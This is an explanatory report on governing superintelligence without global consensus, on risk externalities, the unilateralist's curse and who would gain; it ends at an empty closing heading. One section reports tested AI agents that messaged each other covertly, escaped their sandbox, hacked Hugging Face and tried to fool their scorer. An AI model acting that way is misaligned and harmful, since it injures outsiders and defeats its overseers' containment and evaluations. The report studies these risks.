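# Whether Superintelligence Can Be Governed Safely Without Global Consensus, and Who Bears the Risks and Gets the Gains

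## The claim and what it assumes

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No one has built it yet, though several of the largest AI companies say they intend to. One argument against letting them is that, without global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence and only a few will enjoy the gains. The founder of YouCongress made this argument on 22 October 2025 in *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. *Tackling Moloch*, another post, describes YouCongress as a website where people vote on policy questions, delegate their votes and read what public figures have said about those questions.

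The founder wrote to explain a signature on the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, had launched the same day. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A preamble lists the signatories' worries, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and human extinction.

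The signatories are an unusually mixed group. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Prince Harry, a papal adviser on AI and five Nobel laureates. The total number of signatures is less clear. The institute counted more than 15,000 on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 a few weeks later. The latest count on the Statement's own page is 71,390, of which 5,000 came through the campaign group Ekō, but a list of open letters on the institute's main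 site shows 134,015 for the same text. The lower total at least comes with an account of what it includes.

Readers have also disagreed about what the signatories want. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the text as a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. Russell rejects both words. He describes the text in the press release as "a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology whose own developers think it might cause extinction. His reading fits the wording, since the prohibition is conditional. In practice the difference is small for now, because no one can yet show that superintelligence would be safe, and the prohibition would stop development until someone can.

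Definitions of superintelligence vary. Hardin's press release describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement's wording is "essentially all". A prohibition would apply much earlier under the first wording. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the Accord uses the term for AI in general. From here on, this report uses the Statement's stricter definition.

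Frontier developers, meaning the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models, have moved much closer to that threshold since the Statement appeared. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The best Chinese models are some months behind. AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest discussion of where this could lead. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic co-wrote it in a personal capacity. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports the figures that Chan and colleagues take from Anthropic. AI's share of approved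 code there rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI did under only light supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that years of AI progress would take months or less. If that happened, a lead of a few months (the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability) could equal years of progress at the old pace.

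### Three propositions in one sentence

The founder argues that the danger of superintelligence crosses borders while the gains stay with whoever builds it, so only global consensus is safe.

Both propositions concern safety and fairness. A danger that crosses borders threatens people who had no part in the decision to create it, which is unfair to them. The division of gains is a question of justice, but it also affects safety, because those who stand to gain may be the ones who decide how much risk to run.

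Suppose that building superintelligence carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs every person an amount *L*. If the catastrophe does not happen, each person in the builder's country (an insider) gains *G* and each person elsewhere (an outsider) gains a smaller amount *g*. The gamble is worth taking for an insider when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, and for an outsider when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*. With invented values of 100 for *L*, 25 for *G* and 1 for *g*, an insider should accept any risk of catastrophe below 20%, while an outsider should refuse any risk above about 1%, even though both face the same danger. Because the builder's country makes the decision, the unequal division of gains leads it to run risks that most of the world would turn down. The founder reasons in the same way, writing "I might accept some risk in building it" if superintelligence were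 to benefit all humanity.

The third proposition does not follow from the first two, even if both are true. If a danger reaches everyone, everyone has a stake in preventing it, but who has the power to prevent it depends mostly on how many actors can build superintelligence. If only a handful can, a handful of agreements might be enough, and everyone else would be safer without having signed anything. The third proposition needs the further assumption that no smaller group could contain the danger or spread the gains, and the founder does not argue for this.

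Some of the people who most want a prohibition do not think it requires global consensus. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes a treaty whose members would agree not to develop superintelligence at home and would deter outsiders from trying, using export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti thinks this is feasible because the most capable models need so much compute (specialised chips and the processing done on them), and only a few firms make the chips. Miotti also expects this advantage to fade, perhaps within a few years, as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute that organised the Statement on Superintelligence, goes further and proposes acting without a treaty. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published in September,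 he asked every country to use its own law to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for harm, halt recursive self-improvement and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the market. A country could begin most of these measures without waiting for others to agree.

The founder's own forecast also fits poorly with the conclusion. In the post, the United States and China build superintelligence and then stop every other country from doing so, "with force if necessary". If two states could enforce a monopoly against the whole world, one might expect them to be able to enforce a prohibition too. A fair reply is that they would have superintelligence to enforce the monopoly, but only ordinary diplomacy and coercion to enforce a prohibition. The dispute is then about what particular groups of states can do with particular tools, and the fact that the danger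 reaches everyone cannot settle that.

The gains need separate treatment because agreement by every country would not distribute them. Every state could join a treaty that left all the profits with one company. Two countries could also build superintelligence under a deal between themselves and give away much of the proceeds. The phrase "global consensus" obscures the difference between how many governments sign and how widely the benefits spread.

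### Whose consensus

The founder never defines the phrase, and people in this debate use it for at least four things: agreement among scientists, public support, agreement among the few states whose developers could build superintelligence, and agreement among all states.

The Statement's first condition, scientific consensus, is demanding because scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely and controllably. Most of the recent evidence about scientific opinion instead shows agreement that superintelligence is dangerous. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that a large group of researchers signed an open letter in October 2026 that called for such a regulator and also pressed for companies to make AI breaches public. Four hundred signatures show that alarm is common among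 experts. They do not measure how many experts disagree, but that hardly matters under the Statement, because disagreement about safety keeps the prohibition in place. The Statement does not define "broad" consensus or name a body that would declare the condition met.

The evidence on the second condition, public support, is so far mainly American. In the poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of respondents thought that no one should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current unregulated development. In the press release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people with no opinion, so 64% is the better guide. A later survey of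 1,004 likely US voters, which the institute published with the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), found that more than eight in ten favoured human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and results in this format depend a good deal on how attractive the pollster makes the alternative. Neither survey covers people outside the United States and China, the group that most concerns the founder.

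The Statement does not mention a treaty or governments. Other campaigners do ask for agreements between states. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge that popular video creators are promoting in 2026, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but does not specify how many countries would have to join. Commentators tend to conflate these demands. Williams, in *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, describes the Statement as a call for a global prohibition and for democratic oversight, though neither is in its text, and then warns against building superintelligence "without global consensus and proven safety mechanisms". Williams can hardly mean scientific consensus here, since the phrase lists proof of safety separately.

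The founder seems to mean something closer to agreement among governments, objecting in the post to building superintelligence "without major international reform" and closing with an appeal to act before a few nations decide for everybody. On that reading, it matters a great deal whether the argument needs all states to agree or only the leading ones. Requiring universal agreement gives every government a veto, while requiring agreement only among the leading states limits the veto to those that could build superintelligence anyway. Neither agreement exists. According to Aguirre, during the UN General Assembly of September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Those 22 countries are roughly a ninth of the UN's membership, and with the United States opposed,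 an agreement among the leading states is at present no easier to complete than a universal one.

### Losing control, or keeping it

A reader on LessWrong raised a more basic objection to *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, asking why a superintelligence would obey its makers, or care about political divisions between humans at all, as the founder seemed to assume. The founder agreed that "the primary risk is uncontrolled alignment failure" and explained that the post deals with what happens *if* developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The founder described the monopoly as a second risk that would remain once the first was gone.

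That exchange, which follows the post in *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, separates two cases that call for different remedies. In the first, the builder loses control, and people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. In the second, the builder keeps control and holds a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence. Researchers who study the transition to advanced AI usually treat these cases separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover and the concentration of power as separate challenges, and Chan and colleagues distinguish the loss of human control from the weakening of checks on power.

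Many signatories have only the first branch in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, signed because he thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that no one should build it until that risk, and the risk of losing control over the future, is very low. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight that would let people stay in control. If they are right, the second half of the founder's claim does not apply, because there are no gains to divide. The builder's citizens die or lose control over the future along with everyone else, so a builder that believes the warning has as much reason to stop as anybody.

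On the second branch, the catastrophe does not happen, and the harm is political and economic. The founder expects the first country or countries with superintelligence to shut others out, much as the first nuclear powers did, and perhaps to offer them limited money and technology in return for cooperation. The founder argues that a monopoly on superintelligence would limit "the means of invention itself", where a monopoly on weapons limits the means of destruction, and so could permanently hold back technological progress for the rest of humanity, which is the cage in the title. The post treats the United States and China as the monopolists throughout, but the leading American developers are private companies, and a company that kept control of a superintelligence might not share the gains with its own country either.

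The short form of the claim takes its risks from the first branch, where control fails and everybody stands to lose, and its gains from the second, where control holds and a few stand to win. That is a coherent description of a gamble before anyone knows the outcome. But a measure that deals with one branch may do nothing about the other, and the Statement on Superintelligence is an example. Suppose scientists came to agree that one company could build a superintelligence and keep it under control, and a large majority of the public in that company's country approved. On a natural reading, both of the Statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition would then be met. The company could go ahead, and everyone else could end up in the founder's cage.

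## How one developer's risk becomes everyone's

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who cause it, as with pollution from a factory. Superintelligence would create a risk externality, because part of the danger would fall on people who had no say in whether to build it. How much this distorts a developer's decision depends on how its share of the gain compares with its share of the loss.

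In the earlier example of insiders and outsiders, everyone faced the same loss and only the gains differed. When the losses differ too, a builder that considers only its own interests goes ahead if (1 − *p*) × its gain exceeds *p* × its loss, where *p* is still the chance of catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 90% chance of bringing the world a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The country that builds it would take 60 of the gain or bear 40 of the loss, leaving everyone else with 40 of the gain or 960 of the loss. The expected value is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40, or +50, for the country and 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 960, or −60, for everyone else. The total is −10, so the country has good reason to build something that would, on average, leave the world worse off.

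The world breaks even at a risk of about 9%, where (1 − *p*) × 100 equals *p* × 1,000. The country itself breaks even at 60%, and the rest of the world at 4%. The table gives the expected result for each at several risk levels.

| Chance of catastrophe | Builder's country | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +58 | +20 | +78 |
| 5% | +55 | −10 | +45 |
| 10% | +50 | −60 | −10 |
| 25% | +35 | −210 | −175 |
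| 70% | −10 | −660 | −670 |

The country tolerates so much risk because it takes 60% of the gain and only 4% of the loss. If it also bore 60% of the loss, its break-even point would be 9%, the same as the world's. A large gain for the builder therefore does not distort the decision if the builder bears an equally large share of the loss. Aguirre's proposal to make AI companies and their executives liable for harm would increase that share. At a risk of 5%, the world comes out ahead but everyone outside the country comes out behind, though in principle the builder could compensate them.

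A loss share of 4% is plausible. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so it would bear about 4% of the harm from a catastrophe that hurt everyone equally. A company's position can be even more lopsided, because shareholders cannot lose more money than they put in. A company that stood to make 10 or lose 1 would break even on average at a 91% risk of catastrophe.

### When any one actor can go ahead

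Even developers that cared about everyone equally could take too much risk, because they might misjudge how large it is. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of actors, any one of whom can take a step that would affect all the others. Each wants to take it only if it serves the common good, and each estimates its value with some error. If the step is harmful, most of them may see this and hold back, but their restraint doesn't stop an actor who has overestimated its value, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the prize's value.

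If *N* actors each have an independent chance *q* of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is 10%, that chance is 10% with one actor, 41% with five, and 88% with twenty.

The 41% figure assumes that the five developers judge independently, which does not fit AI developers well. They read the same research, hire one another's staff and test their models in similar ways, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same judgment, the chance that any of them wrongly went ahead would be 10%, the same as for a single developer. If they shared a judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25%.

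Shared judgments are less reassuring than these figures suggest. Five actors who share a single judgment with a 10% error rate would all be wrong 10% of the time. If they judged independently, they would all be wrong only one time in 100,000, so someone would nearly always object. Whatever makes their judgments alike may also make them less accurate. If every developer has a financial stake in concluding that its product is safe, *q* may be well above 10% for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues describe another bias, which arises because some actors decide early on that a project is a bad idea and never acquire the ability to carry it out. Those who can carry it out are therefore more optimistic than average.

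Actors who recognise the problem can pool their evidence, insist on a more favourable estimate before acting, or leave the decision to the group. In one version of the model, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. American microbiologists left the decision to the group in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The Asilomar conference agreed guidelines the following February.

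National laws would not solve the problem for a danger that crosses borders. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, if everyone defers to national law, the country with the most favourable view of the project is the one most likely to allow it. This partly supports the founder of YouCongress, because it means that governments deciding separately are unsafe even when all of them mean well. But *N* includes only the actors able to build superintelligence, so an agreement among those few would remove the curse. Requiring every country's consent would cause the opposite error, because the country with the most pessimistic estimate would decide.

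The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this idea. It relies heavily on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity, since much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. This is a good objection to conformity as a general habit, but a weaker one when a mistake could be final. One of their examples of a unilateral blunder is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland, but Australians survived the mistake. The historical record could not include a project that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it.

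### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI model that takes many steps on a computer by itself.) OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit flaws in software (OpenAI, 2026). It had turned off some safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and ran the tests in an environment without direct internet access.

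The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

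According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store and found Hugging Face users' login details that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to gain control of parts of its infrastructure and download four private code repositories. OpenAI at first believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

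Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run these tests. Its staff detected and stopped the intrusion but did not know whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its model until 20 July, a week after it happened. OpenAI had been in a much better position than Hugging Face to prevent the attack. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the tests on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package store, and it took the store offline. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

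The incident is good evidence that one developer's system can harm outsiders even when no one at the developer chose to put them at risk. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. These models were not superintelligent, OpenAI had removed safeguards that it uses in its products, and it never intended to release the research model. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the victim contained them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do worse, or how the behaviour arose in training. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

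Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, nevertheless treats the incident as a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from a competitor of OpenAI, though Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, so it is hard to blame the problem on one careless firm.

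Damage on that scale would cross borders. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, contrasts AI with nuclear arsenals, which belong to a handful of states and are kept in known places. The contrast is weaker for superintelligence, because only a few developers could build it at first, but the systems it could damage are everywhere.

### Selfishness or misjudgment

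The invented example becomes implausible if the catastrophe is human extinction. The country accepts a possible loss of 40 for a possible gain of 60. If the 40 represents the death of all its citizens, the gain would have to be worth one and a half times all their lives, and few governments would value it that highly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead think that anyone who goes ahead with building superintelligence has misjudged the odds. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no country that understood the threat would want to build it, because its own people would die too. They point out that even North Korea, which flouted international law to develop nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies. In their view, people who expect some country to defy a ban are picturing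 a gamble with a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that a reckless state might take those odds, but they think the real odds are so bad that building superintelligence would be "global suicide".

If they are right about the odds, their conclusion follows. In the table, a risk of 70% leaves even the builder's country worse off, so not building is in that country's interest as well as the world's. The remedy would then be to persuade builders of the danger, since liability and a fairer division of the gains would have little effect on a builder who thought the danger was close to zero. The unilateralist's curse makes this harder, because a single unconvinced builder could still go ahead and put everyone at risk.

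The externality matters most at intermediate levels of risk (9% to 60% in the example), where a builder could fully understand the danger and still choose to gamble. It also matters whenever the builder would survive the catastrophe, such as the attack on the internet that Amodei fears, and selfishness best explains reckless behaviour in such cases.

### How large experts think the risk is

Estimates of *p* vary widely, partly because people have answered different questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the most useful recent survey, because the institute asked how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Assuming slow progress up to 2030,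 the median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, in which AI comes to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the medians were 5% and 10%.

Of the two scenarios, the rapid one is closer to superintelligence, though the question leaves out a permanent loss of control that does not kill people on this scale. The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Most builders would survive such an event, so the externality argument is strongest for this kind of harm.

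An older survey, from 2023, did include loss of control. It asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When organisers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, the average before the event began was 50.5%.

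O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue against asking scientists for probabilities, because doing so hides how uncertain and divided they are. The team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The 3% figure is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, since a person can believe in a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation. Most respondents were also concerned that AI's risks and benefits would both be unequally distributed, which is close to the founder's two premises.

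Individual estimates are more extreme, but they don't come from a representative sample. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate for extinction as 10% to 20%. It also cites Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

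The full range of estimates is wider. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Neither 10% nor any other figure here is a measurement. The surveys suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares hold a minority view about the odds, and that many experts put the risk at a level where a builder might knowingly gamble with other people's lives. Whether the gamble would be worth it for the world also depends on the stakes. In the invented example, the loss is ten times the gain. If it were a hundred times the gain, the world's break-even point would drop from 9% to about 1%, and even the panel's 2% figure for slow progress would exceed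 it.

### Whether a careful builder lowers the risk

Some developers accept that the danger is serious but build AI anyway, because they expect someone less careful to build it if they do not. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, attributed this reasoning to the company, writing in a post quoted by TechSpot that people there "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Amodei describes the strategy more favourably, writing that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic has tried to get companies to compete on safety.

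The argument can be sound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careless developer is certain to build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one could do so first with a 10% chance. If the careful developer's success stops the careless one, the risk falls by half. But if the careless developer goes ahead regardless, and the first system offers no protection against the second, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, compared with 20% if the careful developer had stayed out. Even if the careful developer would stop its rival, it raises the risk if the rival had less than an even chance of building superintelligence. Its entry may also speed the rival up, which is how races between developers start.

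Judgments about other people's intentions are easy to get wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. The unilateralist's curse applies to this kind of judgment too. If several developers each wonder whether they are the careful one, the one with the highest opinion of itself is the most likely to go ahead.

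Few developers, if any, can show that their own chance of causing a catastrophe with superintelligence is low. Hubinger said in September that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Amodei no longer thinks that one company's caution is enough. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but he also called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

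## Who would receive the gains

The founder of YouCongress expects the gains of superintelligence to stay in the United States, China or both. "Gains" can mean the benefits of using the technology, the profits from owning it, or the power to decide who else may use it and on what terms. A country could get cheap medicine from a superintelligence that it does not own and has no say over.

### How a builder could keep the gains

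A builder that kept control of its superintelligence could sell its services, pay the profits to its shareholders and pay taxes to its home government. AI companies already sell their models this way, but their costs are enormous, and profits on the scale that superintelligence might bring are still a forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

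The builder could also reserve its strongest models for itself and a few chosen partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it held back Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of flaws in software thought to be secure. According to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*, roughly 200 organisations got access through Project Glasswing to look for such flaws. Anthropic restricted access for security reasons, but by choosing the partners it also decided who could defend themselves first. The Next Web names eleven organisations that launched the programme with Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States.

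The developer with the best model can use it to speed up its own research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) repeats Anthropic's figure that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, and no developer has yet used faster research to gain a permanent lead over its rivals.

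Military use has begun too. The same article cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A decisive military advantage is still a forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei, who heads a company that works with the American security services, imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and so on. His analogy is that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

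In the last step of the founder's scenario, the builder uses its advantage to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Nobody has kept rivals from developing AI. American controls on chip exports make it harder for Chinese developers to compete but have not stopped them. The founder's forecast depends mostly on this last step, because a builder that could not keep rivals out would probably lose much of its profit to competition, as most innovators have.

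### Why innovators usually keep so little

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

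Nordhaus measured Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits a firm makes because it has innovated. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and one firm finds a way to make it for $90. If nobody can copy the method, the firm can charge almost $100 and keep nearly the whole saving. As rivals learn the method, the price falls towards $90 and customers get the saving instead. Nordhaus derived equations that link these profits to productivity growth and applied them to American businesses outside farming. He concluded that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year.

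A simplified version of the calculation treats an innovation as worth the same amount every year. If *a* is the share of that value the innovator keeps at first, *d* is the annual rate at which that share shrinks, and *r* is the annual rate at which future money loses value relative to money today, the innovator keeps *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*) of the total value. With *a* at 7%, *d* at 20% and *r* at 9%, the innovator keeps 2.2%. The table holds *r* at 9% and varies *a* and *d*, using invented values in every row but the first.

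| Case | Share kept at first | Rate at which it shrinks | Share kept in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's average innovator | 7% | 20% a year | 2% |
| Ordinary start, no copying | 7% | 0 | 7% |
| Large share at first, very fast copying | 50% | 100% a year | 4% |
| Large share at first, no copying | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Even a permanent monopoly would keep only 7% of the gains if it began with an ordinary innovator's share. To keep most of them, a builder would have to take a large share at the start and also prevent copying.

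A company that builds superintelligence might keep its share of the gains from shrinking, as in the founder's scenario, where it stops anyone else from catching up. It could also take a larger share at the start, because it would not have to sell access to the superintelligence. Most inventors supply tools to other businesses because they cannot run every business themselves. A company with a superintelligence could design the drugs, write the software and manage the factories, and sell only the results.

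Even then, customers would normally pay no more for a drug than it was worth to them, so most would still gain something. But Nordhaus's average is a poor guide to how much, because it comes from half a century of ordinary innovations in an economy full of competitors. It also describes only how innovators and everyone else divided the value, not how countries did. And even 2% of the gain would be more than $2 trillion a year if superintelligence doubled the world's output, which is now somewhat over $100 trillion a year.

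### Cheap, popular and easy to copy

Today's AI fits Nordhaus's pattern well. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

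The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later is falling by about 5-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down. If they are right, the table's row with very fast copying comes closest to describing AI developers today.

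Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect measure of what AI costs in practice. One reader pointed out that useful work also requires repeated attempts, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in cost was due to investors covering the companies' losses. Such losses transfer money from shareholders to users, the opposite of what the founder fears, but a company might stop subsidising its users once it had no competitors.

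AI use has also spread quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the two figures cannot be added. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, a smaller share than those countries' roughly five-sixths of the world's population. In some rich countries two in three people use AI, while in many poor ones only about 5% do. These counts also give the same weight to a student who asks for help with an essay and to a company that runs thousands of AI agents.

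Copying spreads the gains further. Many developers, especially Chinese ones, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a review of its work in 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were at most about a year behind the leading models. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without continually improving its models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

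Superintelligence might not spread as easily as current AI. Open release is one of the main ways people outside the leading countries now get capable AI without anyone's permission. Releasing superintelligence this way would also multiply the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. A developer that believed its system was dangerous would therefore have good reason not to let anyone download it, and governments would have good reason to forbid its release.

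The benefit of falling prices is also limited because they apply to a fixed level of ability. That is enough for someone who wants a good translation. But a bank defending itself against hackers who have the newest model may need the newest model too, in which case last year's would be of little help, even at a thirteenth of the price.

### Where the chips and the profits are

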